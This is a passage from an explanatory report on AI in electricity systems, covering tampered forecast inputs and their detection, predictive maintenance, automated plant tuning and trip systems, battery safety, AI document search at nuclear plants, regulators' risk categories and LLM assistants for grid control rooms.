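Those percentages probably exaggerate the danger to a real grid, and the forecast error is the stronger finding. The simulated operator had no imports and held reserve equal to only 3% of forecast demand, or about 240 MW at a typical demand of 8,000 MW. When the plants chosen a day ahead could not meet demand, the simulation went straight to load shedding. Real operators would have seen demand rising and used the hours in between to respond. But the simulation also left out the limits of transmission lines, which would have made the operator's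 task harder.

Even an ideal demand model would produce some of that error, because its forecast should change with the temperature. A utility therefore has to protect the weather data as well as the model. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) notes that weather data often come from outside companies over external connections, unlike a utility's internal SCADA measurements. The paper studies how a local network recovers from an outage, when staff need to know how much power each reconnected area will draw and false weather data can lead to a flawed restoration plan.

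An attacker could start earlier, by altering the observations that feed a learned weather model. One defence is to check the result against a physics-based forecast whenever the learned model predicts extreme weather. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) points out that nothing triggers this check if the attacker hides an approaching extreme. For an electricity company, hiding an extreme is worse than faking one, because a hidden cold spell leaves needed plants switched off. Comparing the two forecasts every day would close this gap.

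Older statistical methods are vulnerable too. *A Self-scaled Approximate $\ell_0$ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) deals with tampering in historical demand records, which can distort even an ordinary regression fitted to them. Neural networks vary in how vulnerable they are. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (2023) tested two kinds and found that the one that predicts the output of individual wind farms was fairly robust.

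### Detecting false inputs

Recent defences focus on large forecasting models that have been trained on many kinds of time series, which a company can use without training its own. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check*, split a series of past readings into shorter ones, for example by taking alternate hours, and ask the model for a forecast from each. The forecasts are usually similar when the data are genuine, but tend to differ when an attacker has altered the data, because the attacker tuned the changes to the full series. The method performed strongly on three models and three sets of energy data, including demand from PJM's Northern Illinois area.

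One of the attacked models was Google's TimesFM. Google Cloud's *Charging up* reports that NextEra, a major power company, is deploying version 2.5 of it.

Ma and colleagues set their alarm threshold by choosing what share of genuine data to reject, for example 1%. At that rate, an hourly forecast would produce about 88 false alarms a year. Staff then need a replacement for the rejected input.

*Detect, Repair and Audit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds a repair step. Six small programs each examine a different group of clues, and a coordinator decides whether to accept the data. If it rejects them, the software filters the suspicious readings, using a similar clean period from the same customer as a guide. The best version scored above 0.91 on every combination of data and attack, where 1 means catching every attack with no false alarms. Repair removed up to 83% of the error the attacks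 added to the inputs. The process took about 8 milliseconds on average, which is faster than a day-ahead forecast needs.

Both defences worked on stored data, where attacks were far more common than they are likely to be in a control room. Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of genuine hours. If one hour in a thousand is under attack, it will raise about 50 false alarms for each attack it catches. Record cold is the hardest case because genuine readings then look unlike any in the past. A filter that changed them to resemble a normal winter day would cause the kind of error it was meant to prevent.

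### How much the safeguards absorb

Operators have always had imperfect forecasts. They hold reserves, compare several predictions and correct them by hand, which is a good safeguard against ordinary errors. Campbell's *Operationalizing Uncertainty* describes a MISO platform that combines net load, past days with similar conditions, risks to gas pipelines and the forecasts of neighbouring operators. To mislead operators, a faulty demand model would have to disagree with much of that information without anyone noticing.

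Comparing demand forecasts is a weaker safeguard when they share an input. A wrong temperature forecast will cause errors in the demand models and also make a search for similar past days pick the wrong days. Adding a separate weather supplier is therefore better protection than adding another demand model that uses the first supplier's forecasts.

Human adjustment works best when people have information that the model lacks, such as news of a factory closure. It is less useful against a false temperature change of one or two degrees that looks plausible. People also need time to notice that old patterns no longer hold. Weekday peak demand in PJM's area fell by an average of 10.4% between March and May 2020, during the pandemic, and Walter and colleagues cite this as an example of how changing conditions can make a trained model outdated. They also describe a promising model of power exchanges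 with neighbouring grids that PJM abandoned because it had no dedicated staff to maintain it, which was safer than leaving the model in use unattended.

After a bad forecast, staff need to find out whether tampering, a broken data feed or bad luck caused it. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) doubted that most utilities could reconstruct what an AI system had read and done. Ordinary data errors can also last a long time. ERCOT traced most of its pricing anomalies to wrong inputs to its dispatch software, and some could go undetected for more than six months.

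Reserves are the strongest of the three safeguards because they work whatever caused the error. But operators are beginning to use machine learning to set them too. Parran's *Building Trust in LLMs* lists predicting uncertainty for "dynamic reserves" among MISO's uses of AI. There is a good case for this because a fixed reserve is too large on calm days and may be too small before a storm. ERCOT notes that calculating its reserve needs once a year can underestimate them.

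One wrong input could lower both the demand forecast and the reserve. If a false mild forecast cut the reserve in the earlier example from 2,500 to 1,800 MW, the shortage would grow from 500 to 1,200 MW. Operators can avoid much of this risk by letting the model raise the reserve freely but never lower it below a fixed minimum, calculated from past extremes and the largest plant that could fail.

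## Monitoring and control of power plants

After a system operator has scheduled a power plant, the plant's staff have to keep it running without damaging it or hurting anyone. AI can predict which equipment will fail, and it can recommend or set operating points, such as the flow of fuel to a burner or the angle of a wind turbine's blades. It could also decide when to shut equipment down to prevent an accident, which is called a safety function. A wrong safety decision can kill people, whereas a wrong failure prediction usually leads only to an afternoon's inspection.

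### From sensor history to work order

Power plants traditionally either service machines on a fixed schedule, which means taking many healthy ones apart, or wait until something breaks. Predictive maintenance aims to repair a machine shortly before it would fail. The process might go like this for a bearing in a large cooling-water pump.

1. Engineers gather several years of readings from the plant's database, such as bearing temperature, vibration, load and water temperature. They delete periods when the pump was off, a sensor was broken or a known fault was developing.
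2. They train a model to estimate what the bearing temperature should be at a given load and water temperature.
3. The model runs on live readings. Suppose it estimates 71°C and the sensor shows 76°C. When the pump was healthy, the gap between the two had a standard deviation of 1.2°C, so the reading is (76 − 71) / 1.2, or about 4.2, standard deviations too high.
4. The software raises an alarm if the gap stays above three standard deviations for, say, six hours. The wait filters out brief disturbances.
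5. An engineer looks for the cause by testing the sensor, checking the vibration and taking an oil sample.
6. If the bearing is wearing out, a planner writes a work order with the task, the parts and a deadline, and picks a time when the plant can spare the pump.
7. The crew replaces the bearing and records its condition. Engineers use that record to judge the model.

A conventional alarm set at 95°C would not have gone off at any point. The model learns normal behaviour because plants have plenty of healthy readings and very few records of failures. A technical report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, evaluates a detector of this kind and proposes it for the regular tests that reactor owners must carry out on pumps and valves.

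The method has a weakness at step 1. If a bearing was already wearing out unnoticed during the training period, the model will treat the wear as normal.

Duke Energy, a large US utility, has used such software for years in a central office that monitors turbines and other machines at many plants. The supplier, AVEVA, says a single early warning there avoided more than $4 million in costs. That figure depends on a guess about how badly the machine would have failed.

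### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company monitors 1,000 machines, of which 10 are failing. Its model catches 90% of the failing machines and raises false alarms on 5% of the healthy ones. It therefore flags 9 failing machines and 49 or 50 healthy ones, so only 9 of 58 or 59 alarms are real. It also misses one failing machine. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 15\%$$

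where $p$ is the share of machines that are failing, $s$ is the share of those that the model catches, and $f$ is the false alarm rate among healthy machines.

A supplier could truthfully advertise that this model catches 90% of failures, even though most of its alarms would be false. The model is still useful because engineers would have to check only 59 machines instead of 1,000. But there is a 43% chance that five alarms in a row will all be false, and an engineer who has found nothing wrong five times may not hurry to check the sixth machine.

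Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would make nearly two thirds of the alarms real. But engineers usually do this by raising the alarm threshold, which also makes the model miss more failing machines. A second check that uses different evidence, such as the oil sample, is a better way to filter out false alarms.

The same figures are a reason not to let such a model shut machines down by itself, since it would stop about 50 healthy machines to catch nine failing ones. If the machines were large generators, the unnecessary shutdowns could threaten the electricity supply more than the faults would. CISA lists unnecessary downtime and safety incidents among the possible effects of AI alarm errors.

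### When the model replaces the inspection

The machine that the model misses matters much less if technicians still make their rounds. For example, they might inspect every machine once a quarter and find 8 of the 10 that are failing. If their mistakes are independent of the model's, the two together will miss an average of 0.2 failing machines. Technicians will probably find the fault that the model missed at their next inspection, at most three months away. If the company has cancelled inspections, the fault will last until the machine breaks or someone happens to notice.

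On these numbers, the model alone still does better than inspection alone, missing one failing machine instead of two. Companies therefore have a reason to cut inspections, and opening a healthy machine can also introduce a fault. But the two methods miss different faults. A temperature sensor on a bearing cannot detect a cracked foundation bolt or oil dripping towards a hot pipe, while a technician walking past may see both. If a model misses a fault because no sensor measures it, it will miss that fault every month on every machine of the same design.

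Cancelling inspections also removes evidence of how often the model misses a failing machine. After the model has flagged 59 machines, about 941 remain, and one of them is failing. A random inspection of 100 of these would include that machine only about 11% of the time, so a company needs years of sampling, or data from many plants, to learn the model's miss rate. Companies would be wise to lengthen inspection intervals gradually, starting with machines whose failure would hurt nobody.

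### Finding better settings

Vistra, a Texas power company, uses AI to help choose operating points for its power plants. At its Martin Lake coal plant, a neural network trained on two years of data recommended settings that would produce the same output with less fuel. Operators received recommendations about every half hour and decided whether to follow them. McKinsey, the consultancy that helped build the tool, reported in 2022 that Vistra had extended it to 67 generating units at 26 plants and improved their efficiency by about 1% on average.

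Operators could ignore the recommendations if they were wrong, but closed-loop tuning changes the settings without waiting for their approval. Most modern gas turbines mix their fuel with plenty of air before burning it, which keeps the flame relatively cool. A hotter flame produces more nitrogen oxides, which pollute the air, while a cooler one produces more carbon monoxide and may go out. Some settings also make the flame pulsate, and the pressure waves can crack metal parts. The best setting changes with the weather, the fuel and wear, so a turbine that specialists tuned in summer may run badly in winter.

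An automatic tuner for a gas turbine measures emissions, pulsations and exhaust temperature. It estimates how a small change in the split of fuel between nozzles would affect them, makes the change and learns from the result. GE sells software that works broadly like this. Coal boilers have a similar trade-off with air. Too much air carries heat up the chimney, but too little can let unburnt, explosive gas build up.

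Engineers limit what an AI system that tunes a gas turbine's combustion can do. They might let it set one group of nozzles to between 18% and 24% of the fuel, and only in small steps. If an emissions sensor fails, the turbine returns to its last tested settings. These limits belong in the conventional controller, separate from the learned model, so that they apply whatever the model's output. They matter most for controllers trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error, usually in a simulator, to choose the actions that get the highest score. If the simulator is wrong about when a flame goes out, a controller rewarded for low emissions may learn settings that would put out the real flame.

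In a wind farm, each turbine leaves a wake of slower air behind it. Software can turn the front turbine away from the wind to push its wake aside. If it turns 20 degrees, it might lose 12% of its output, while the turbine behind it rises from 60% to 80% of the front turbine's normal output, for a combined gain of about 5%. A faulty wind vane could make the software steer the wake into the second turbine instead. This would waste energy and add to blade fatigue, but it would rarely cause an accident, provided each turbine can still stop itself.

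Hydropower plants can save water by dividing the load well between turbines. But many water turbines vibrate violently at certain partial loads, so an optimiser rewarded only for saving water could wear them out. On 17 August 2009, a turbine cover tore loose at the Sayano-Shushenskaya plant in Siberia, water flooded the machine hall, and 75 people died. AI played no part in the accident. The bolts holding the cover had weakened from fatigue. The turbine's vibration had been growing for months, and the night before, it had repeatedly passed through the load range where it ran rough as it followed changes in demand. Investigators found that the plant had installed a new vibration monitoring system but had not put it into use.

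### Why the trip system is separate

Even a working monitor only warns people, whereas a trip system shuts equipment down when a measurement crosses a fixed limit, without needing a decision from a model or a person.

Turbine trip systems have to be quick and independent because a turbine can suddenly lose its connection to the grid. Steam or hot gas then keeps driving the rotor, but the generator no longer holds it back. With an inertia constant of 5 seconds, a machine at full output starts to speed up by 1 / (2 × 5), or 10% of its normal speed, each second. Trip systems usually act at around 110% of normal speed, which the machine would reach in about one second. If the rotor bursts, it can throw heavy pieces of metal through its casing.

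A tuner that updates every few seconds is too slow to help, and it may be causing the problem. If the tuner and the trip shared a computer, one crash could disable both. The trip therefore needs its own sensors, logic and way of closing the fuel or steam valve. The US code for large boilers requires the logic that cuts off the burners to be separate from the ordinary combustion controls.

Many trip systems have three channels and act when any two agree. If each channel independently fails to detect a dangerous speed once in 100 cases, at least two fail about once in 3,400 cases. If engineers put the same learned model in all three channels and it misjudges one dangerous situation in 1,000, that shared error alone makes the system more than three times as likely to fail as before, however good the sensors are.

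### Batteries that cannot simply be switched off

A grid battery contains thousands of cells, and a battery management system measures their voltage, current and temperature. It also estimates how charged and how worn they are, which no sensor measures directly. Machine learning can estimate wear from small changes in how a cell's voltage rises during charging. This is difficult with lithium iron phosphate cells, a common type, because their voltage barely changes over much of their charge range, so an error of a few thousandths of a volt can become a large error in the estimated charge.

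A damaged or faulty battery cell can short-circuit internally and go into thermal runaway, in which its chemical reactions produce heat faster than the cell can lose it. Thermal runaway can spread to neighbouring cells and release flammable gas. At McMicken in Arizona in 2019, gas from a failed battery exploded after firefighters opened the container's door, badly injuring several of them. In January 2025, a fire at the Moss Landing battery in California led officials to evacuate more than 1,000 people. Both cases show what a missed warning could lead to, though neither is evidence that AI causes fires.

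If a model that estimates a battery's health only helps decide which modules to replace next year, a wrong estimate leaves the fixed voltage and temperature limits in place. If the model also sets how fast the battery may charge, a wrong estimate could lead to a worn cell being charged too fast, helping cause the fault the model was meant to detect. The worst arrangement is to relax the fixed limits because the model estimates that the cells are healthy.

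False alarms are a severe problem in monitoring battery cells because there are so many cells. At a site with 100,000 cells, a detector that wrongly flagged one healthy cell in 1,000 each week would produce about 100 false alarms a week. Staff would be tempted to raise the alarm threshold, but the detector could then miss a faulty cell, and a single cell can start a fire.

A trip is also less effective for a battery than for a turbine. Closing a valve cuts off the turbine's source of energy, but a disconnected battery still holds its charge, and a thermal runaway that has begun will continue. The most dependable safeguards are therefore physical ones, which work even if the model is wrong about the cells. Space between containers limits the spread of fire, and gas detectors and vents reduce the risk of an explosion.

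### Document search at Diablo Canyon

Control rods stop a nuclear reactor's chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel still gives off heat equal to about 6% of full power just after shutdown and more than 1% an hour later. In a large reactor, even 1% is tens of megawatts. Pumps must keep removing this heat, and some of them sit idle for months until an emergency, so a small maintenance mistake can have serious consequences.

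In November 2024, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) announced that it was installing Neutron Enterprise, a generative AI tool from the start-up Atomic Canyon, at Diablo Canyon, its nuclear plant in California. According to PG&E's own text, published by BenitoLink as *PG&E launches generative AI solution for nuclear energy sector at Diablo Canyon*, the tool is meant to search for and retrieve documents, save money and improve efficiency. The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025) adds that the tool runs on eight NVIDIA H100 processors and, for now, only helps workers navigate technical documents.

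It was the first on-site generative AI at a US nuclear plant, but not the first AI. The agendas of the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* show that in August 2021 Exelon, then the country's largest nuclear operator, presented software to automate parts of its system for tracking plant problems.

In August 2026 Atomic Canyon offered a related product, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), to all US nuclear plants. It developed NIVA with three industry bodies, which had chosen the company through a competition, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes one assistant that uses regulations and industry guidance to answer questions and another that searches reports of past events. Neutron does the same job inside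 a plant, using that plant's own procedures, maintenance history and engineering records.

These tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds passages close in meaning to the question and an LLM uses them to write an answer. Atomic Canyon trained its retrieval models on more than 53 million pages of NRC data because general search software often misses nuclear terms and acronyms. Retrieval makes invented answers less likely, but the LLM can still misinterpret a passage, and the search can find the wrong one.

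By October 2026, most of the 94 US reactors had adopted some form of AI, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). The article adds that the LLMs from Atomic Canyon and its competitor Nuclearn "report to humans and don't go anywhere near power plant operations".

### Following a wrong answer into a repair

A document search tool can create a safety risk by giving maintenance staff a wrong answer. For example, a planner might ask how tightly to fasten the bolts on a standby cooling pump. The tool might find a passage about an older gasket and answer 90 newton-metres when the correct value is 140. Nuclear Engineering International describes Neutron, one such tool, as retrieving "the exact answer" from the plant's private servers. Copying an answer that looks exact is easier than reading ten documents, so staff may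 use it without checking.

The planner puts 90 in the work order. A reviewer finds the number plausible and approves it. The crew follows the instructions exactly and tests the pump for 20 minutes, and the gasket holds. The pump goes back to standby, where nothing reveals the mistake. Months later, the pump has to run for days in an emergency, and the gasket starts to leak after a few hours.

The plant has a second pump for this situation, but the crew serviced it a month after the first, using the same work order. The tool has therefore helped disable two independent pumps, even though it had no connection to any pump or valve.

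Several barriers could have stopped this. US nuclear plants must control their documents so that crews work from approved, current procedures. A planner who opened the source passage would have seen that the gasket was wrong, and a longer test might have exposed the leak. Assigning a different planner to the second pump would also have helped, unless both planners asked the same tool.

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the planner. Suppose staff at each of 94 reactors use two answers a day in work on safety equipment, and one answer in 200 is wrong in a way that matters. That makes about 340 such answers a year. If planners catch 90% of them, reviewers catch 80% of the rest and tests reveal half of what remains, three or four a year will get through. If planners come to trust the tool and catch only half, about 17 will.

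NIVA may well reduce the total number of errors, since planners also made mistakes before these tools existed and keyword search can miss a warning that NIVA would find. Companies need to measure the error rate in finished work orders with and without NIVA, rather than how often users like its answers. The nuclear industry had few tools for measuring errors even in the AI's answers. In September 2025, a news item alongside the American Nuclear Society's *Blue Wave recognized with IAEA innovation award* reported that nuclear AI lacked standard benchmarks and that Atomic Canyon and Idaho National Laboratory were working to develop some.

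Developers are also starting to extend AI search tools to repair planning. In August 2026, NIVA's developers were preparing a troubleshooting assistant, with a pilot due later in the year. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026) describes the assistant's purpose as "AI-assisted plans for degraded components or system conditions", and labels all the screenshots in the presentation as unverified output. PG&E has similar ambitions for Neutron, which Utility Dive reports could become a "copilot" in maintenance, operations and engineering.

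### Maintenance and fuel planning at reactors

Nuclear companies use AI for more than document search. *Nuclear Industry Use of AI* (Slider and Voelsing, 2025) counted hundreds of use cases across all plant departments. *AI in nuclear operations* (Martin and Tylecote, 2026) found more than 60 deployments in the US fleet, about 60% of them in use without proper measurement of their benefits. The second article is advertising by ScottMadden, a consultancy, so its admission of weak evidence is more credible than its praise would be.

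Nuclear plant workers report every problem they notice, from a cracked pavement to a sticking valve, and staff sort the reports by importance. AI is now commonly used to do the first sorting and pass unusual cases to a person, and this use seems to get less caution than it deserves. A report that the AI wrongly marks as minor may wait for weeks. Because most reports are minor, good average accuracy can hide the few mistakes that matter, as it can with demand forecasts. Checking a random sample of the reports marked minor would help, as it does with machines that a maintenance model has marked healthy.

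AI also helps plan reactor fuel. Operators of boiling water reactors must keep the heat in each part of the fuel within thermal limits. Because they cannot predict exactly how close the fuel will come to those limits, they add margin when they decide how to load it, which uses more fresh fuel. Software from Blue Wave AI Labs makes this prediction more accurately. The U.S. Department of Energy's *New AI Tools Could Save Constellation Reactor Fleet Millions* reports that Constellation, which runs the country's largest nuclear fleet, planned to extend the software to more of its reactors after a three-year project. If a prediction proves too optimistic, operators can see the margin shrinking during operation and reduce power, so the mistake would cost money but the fuel would stay within its limits. This safeguard works only because the actual margin is measured independently of the prediction.

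Predictive maintenance requires more care when applied to safety equipment. Idaho National Laboratory (2025) examined how sensors, physics-based models and machine learning could help meet the testing rules for safety-related components. Continuous monitoring might reveal a failing valve between scheduled tests. It can reveal much less about an idle pump, because the bearings do not heat up or vibrate. Cancelling such a pump's test run because a model detects no anomaly would remove the best evidence that the pump works.

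### Regulators' levels and categories

The NRC's 2023 *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* sorts possible uses of AI into levels by how much they rely on people. The NRC calls these levels notional, and they are not legal categories. The examples on the right are illustrations.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no AI | Nothing | Shutdown at a fixed pressure limit |
| 1: insight | Assists people in ways that would not affect plant safety or control | Finding reading for a training course |
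| 2: collaboration | Makes recommendations that could affect safety or control, which a person checks and carries out | Drafting a repair plan for a standby pump |
| 3: operation | Makes decisions and acts under human supervision | Adjusting reactor power while operators watch |
| 4: fully autonomous | Operates and adapts without relying on people | Running a remote reactor with no operators |

By these definitions, the same search tool moves from level 1 to level 2 when a planner uses its answer to repair a safety pump. A plant that approved the tool only once, at level 1, could miss this change.

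The NRC distinguishes autonomy from automation. A reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down automatically, is automation because engineers wrote its rules in advance. In an autonomous system, training on data determines what the system does and when. A fully automatic shutdown can therefore be at level 0 on the NRC's autonomy scale.

In September 2024 the NRC, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) and the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) published joint principles, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The principles are not requirements or official guidance, and one country's approval of a use does not bind the others. The paper groups AI uses into four regions by how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has. A failure would have little or no direct effect on safety in regions one and two,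 but could seriously affect it in regions three and four. The AI has more autonomy in region two than in region one. People have time to check its output in region three but may not in region four.

The pump repair belongs in region three, where the regulators' examples include AI that helps maintain safety systems. The regulators warn that an "unrevealed error" could have serious effects and that AI used at several reactors could lead to common-cause failures. Their example for region four is control and protection algorithms optimised by AI. In that region, either the AI has to work properly or sturdier equipment has to limit the damage when it fails.

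Low-risk uses of AI can also have indirect effects. The regulators describe an AI system that recommends less maintenance on a plant's steam turbine, which is not itself a reactor safety system. With less maintenance, the turbine trips unnecessarily more often, and each trip can force the reactor to shut down. The protection system works each time, but it has to act more often than its designers intended. A company that assessed only the turbine would miss this risk.

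For the highest-risk uses, CNSC, ONR and NRC advise using the simplest suitable technology and several independent layers of defence. They write that some failures could be so serious that using AI "would be very challenging to justify". But they do not assume that avoiding AI is safer. For example, if a robot can handle radioactive material in a sealed box, the lower radiation dose to workers may outweigh a small risk that the robot damages the box.

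### Reactor control and the rules in 2026

Using AI to control a reactor is a much larger step than using it to search documents. POWER Magazine's *Nuclear Power Direct* (2026) reports that Idaho National Laboratory and NVIDIA are working on PROMETHEUS, a planned demonstration of an autonomous reactor driven by AI. Such a controller could be reasonably safe if it adjusted power only within narrow limits, a conventional protection system could shut the reactor down regardless of its commands, and cooling after shutdown worked without the AI.

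Replacing the protection system with a learned model would be far harder to justify. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 demands, engineers need about 30,000 tests with no failures. The tests must also resemble real accidents, which are rare and varied, and retraining the model could mean repeating them. A fixed limit, such as a pressure limit or a relay's 59.5 Hz setting, needs much less testing. The American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* reports that participants in an international project saw considerable value in AI for real-time monitoring, but concluded that being able to explain a model's output was not enough on its own for uses with higher safety consequences.

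The NRC has so far relied mainly on its existing rules. Matt Dennis, an NRC data scientist, says in Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) that a review found them "fairly flexible enough to adapt" to AI, although the agency was considering more specific requirements. However, Nuclear Engineering International lists gaps in the NRC's guidance, including testing before operation, periodic testing afterwards and the assumption that people will be in the control room. Periodic testing is the most pressing gap for the uses now spreading, because a model can become less accurate without any part breaking.

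The NRC has made the most progress on equipment monitoring. NRC (2026) slides from May describe a graded approach that bases scrutiny on four factors: how important the component is to safety, whether the software describes, diagnoses or predicts its condition, what happens if the software fails, and how well proven the method is. A program that predicts wear in a safety pump would therefore face closer review than one that displays the temperature of an office chiller. The NRC was still developing a framework for evaluating machine learning used in equipment monitoring.

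To practise, it has worked with two national laboratories on a mock application for a safety-related use of machine learning in condition monitoring. *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes the exercise, and the team presented a draft report in March 2026.

By November 2026, the NRC had begun replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" on its website, as an executive order of 29 September required. The NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) page explains that both terms refer to the same technologies, so a plant's unchanged document search tool may now count as "super intelligence".

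## Advice to control-room operators

On a quiet shift, a transmission operator watches flows and voltages, approves planned work and asks power plants to adjust their output. If the energy management system simulates a failure that would cause a problem, the operator changes the flows in advance.

When lightning disconnects a line, operators have to work faster. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) breaks the response into steps. The operator reads the measurements, decides whether they are abnormal and why, and works out what would happen if something else failed. The operator then finds the right procedure, tests remedies in a simulation, agrees on one with colleagues, gives the instruction and checks that it worked. In a bad storm, another line may fail before the operator has finished.

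Experienced people often shorten the process of making a decision. The psychologist Gary Klein found that firefighters recognise a situation as similar to one they know and take the first option that seems likely to work. In *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, Kroposki (2025) applies this model to control rooms and looks for places where AI could help. Operators need help most in emergencies, but these are rare, so the AI has few examples to learn from.

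### Estimating the grid's state and ranking failures

Every later decision depends on state estimation, which finds the set of voltages $x$ that best fits all the measurements:

$$\min_x \sum_i \left(\frac{z_i - h_i(x)}{\sigma_i}\right)^2$$

Here $z_i$ is what meter $i$ shows, $h_i(x)$ is what it should show if the voltages were $x$, and $\sigma_i$ is that meter's typical error. Because there are more measurements than unknowns, a bad measurement usually stands out. For example, Choi and colleagues describe a line that appears to carry 58 MW while the breakers connecting it appear to be open, so either the flow reading or the reported breaker positions must be wrong.

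This calculation uses conventional mathematics. In transmission control rooms, it typically finishes within 60 seconds and succeeds about 99.9% of the time. If it runs every five minutes, it fails about once every three or four days. Choi and colleagues propose training a generative model to fill in missing measurements, much as image models learn to fill in hidden parts of a photograph. Local distribution networks would gain the most because they have few meters. But a generated value can look just like a measured one, so the screen has to mark it. Neither method necessarily detects old data, because readings that all froze ten minutes ago are still consistent with one another.

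Ranking possible failures is a better use of machine learning. The simulation model of the Western Interconnection contains 11,006 lines, which makes about 60 million possible pairs of failures. At a hundredth of a second each, one computer would need a week to simulate them all. NLR's *Super Intelligence for the Power Grid* describes learned models that estimate the outcomes quickly, while detailed simulation and human review remain part of the checking. (NLR is the National Laboratory of the Rockies, formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, or NREL.) The detailed simulation corrects the quick model's false alarms, but it can't catch a dangerous pair that the quick model ranks as harmless, because nobody simulates that pair.

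### Too many alarms

Choi and colleagues estimate that an emergency like the Texas storm of February 2021 can produce more than 100,000 alarms a day, or more than one a second, compared with about 1,000 a day normally. Utilities have been asking their software suppliers to solve this problem for over a decade.

Suppose 200 of those 100,000 alarms matter. A filter that keeps 99% of them and lets through 1% of the rest would show the operator about 1,200 alarms and hide two important ones. That is far better than showing everything, since nobody can read an alarm a second. The filter is safer if it moves low-ranked alarms to a second list instead of deleting them, so a colleague can check there when something doesn't make sense.

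Detecting something unusual isn't enough either. PJM tried software that identified anomalies in local demand, and it did show them as a storm crossed the map. But Walter and colleagues report that the anomalies gave no indication of what to do, and PJM dropped the project.

### Trials with outages and procedures

Owners of lines and plants must ask the system operator before taking equipment out of service. If staff approve two outages that look harmless separately, the remaining lines may not withstand one more loss. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, from the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), describes a prototype "co-pilot" that learns from past data and operating procedures to help check such requests. Its supplier, OATI, reports that the prototype cut daily processing from six hours to 30 minutes, with people still making the critical decisions. This figure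 does not measure whether staff now catch more or fewer bad requests.

PJM had less success with a model for identifying which outage tickets involved switching on new equipment. Each company wrote its tickets differently, so PJM would have had to prepare each company's text separately, and it left the job to people. LLMs handle varied wording much better, so that obstacle is probably smaller now. PJM also spent several months testing a chatbot that searched its manuals, and found it imperfect but potentially very useful.

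CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, lists an assistant for alarms and reports among five promising uses in *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*. A badly drafted incident report does no immediate harm. But if it gives the wrong cause and the company later uses an AI tool to search for similar cases, the tool may repeat the mistake as advice.

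| Task | Tool in daily use | What AI would add | Status of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating the grid's state | Best fit to measurements | Missing values | Research proposal |
| Ranking failures | Simulation of listed failures | Screening of many combinations | Research |
| Handling alarms | Fixed limits | Grouping and explanation | Research prototype |
| Checking outage requests | Staff review and simulation | Warnings about suspicious requests | Prototype in California |
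| Finding procedures | Manuals and colleagues | Answers in ordinary language | Pilot at PJM |
| Choosing switching actions | Procedures and simulation | Proposed plans | Research |

Unlike the forecasting models already in use, the LLM assistants that attract most of the attention are still largely in trials.

### Inside eGridGPT

NREL's eGridGPT is an LLM-based assistant for control rooms. Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *eGridGPT*, set out how it is supposed to work.

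1. The operator asks a question, such as how to relieve an overloaded line. Meanwhile, the software receives live SCADA measurements, the estimated state of the grid and the results of simulated failures.
2. The LLM interprets the question in the light of these data and drafts possible actions, which the operator does not see yet.
3. A digital twin, meaning a software copy of the network that uses current data, simulates each action. Only the most promising ones go forward.
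4. The operator can add complications, such as a broken communication link, and the software repeats the simulations.
5. A further filter removes actions that could cause serious disruption, such as disconnecting a critical line.
6. The operator sees the remaining options and decides. The software cannot carry them out.

The design also includes a log of whether each suggestion came from the software or a person. The models run on the utility's own computers because of security rules. Developers would test them on the exam that human operators take, which is a useful minimum, but a person who passes it still needs extensive training on their own part of the grid.

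The simulator is the best part of this design because it checks the LLM's proposed actions against the laws of physics. But it can only test an action on the network model it is given. If SCADA wrongly shows a breaker as closed, the LLM and the simulator will both use that error, so their agreement won't show that the action is safe on the real network.

A plan that passes the simulation can still kill someone. Suppose a crew is repairing a line that has been switched off. Switching it back on might relieve a nearby overload, so the plan would do well in the simulation. Control rooms prevent this with tags, which mark equipment that nobody may operate, and with strict rules for handing a line back after work. Choi and colleagues plan to give the LLM a utility's tagging notes, through training or document search. A note learned in training could be months old, so the software must check the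 live tags, and a separate interlock should block the command even if the software fails to check.

The 2024 test was much more modest than the design. Mistral 7B, a small open model, matched equipment names in the control-room model with the different names planners use. This took it under a minute, compared with several weeks for staff. Simulations based on the converted model closely resembled those from the original. This is useful clerical work, but it doesn't show that the assistant gives good advice in a storm, or how well newer models would perform.

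Kroposki's slides show a later tool, SEA-IT, which explains alarms and asks the operator yes-or-no questions. In the example, many lines appear to be down and no measurements are arriving, so the tool asks whether to restart the communication link. It then finds overloaded lines and asks whether to repeat the power-flow calculation. Finally, it detects falling frequency and asks whether to change the output of power plants.

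These three questions look alike on the screen, but repeating a calculation changes nothing on the grid, while changing the plants' output could make an emergency worse. The operator should also settle the first question before answering the others, because if measurements have stopped arriving, the overloads may not be real. A row of yes-or-no buttons encourages people to answer all three quickly.

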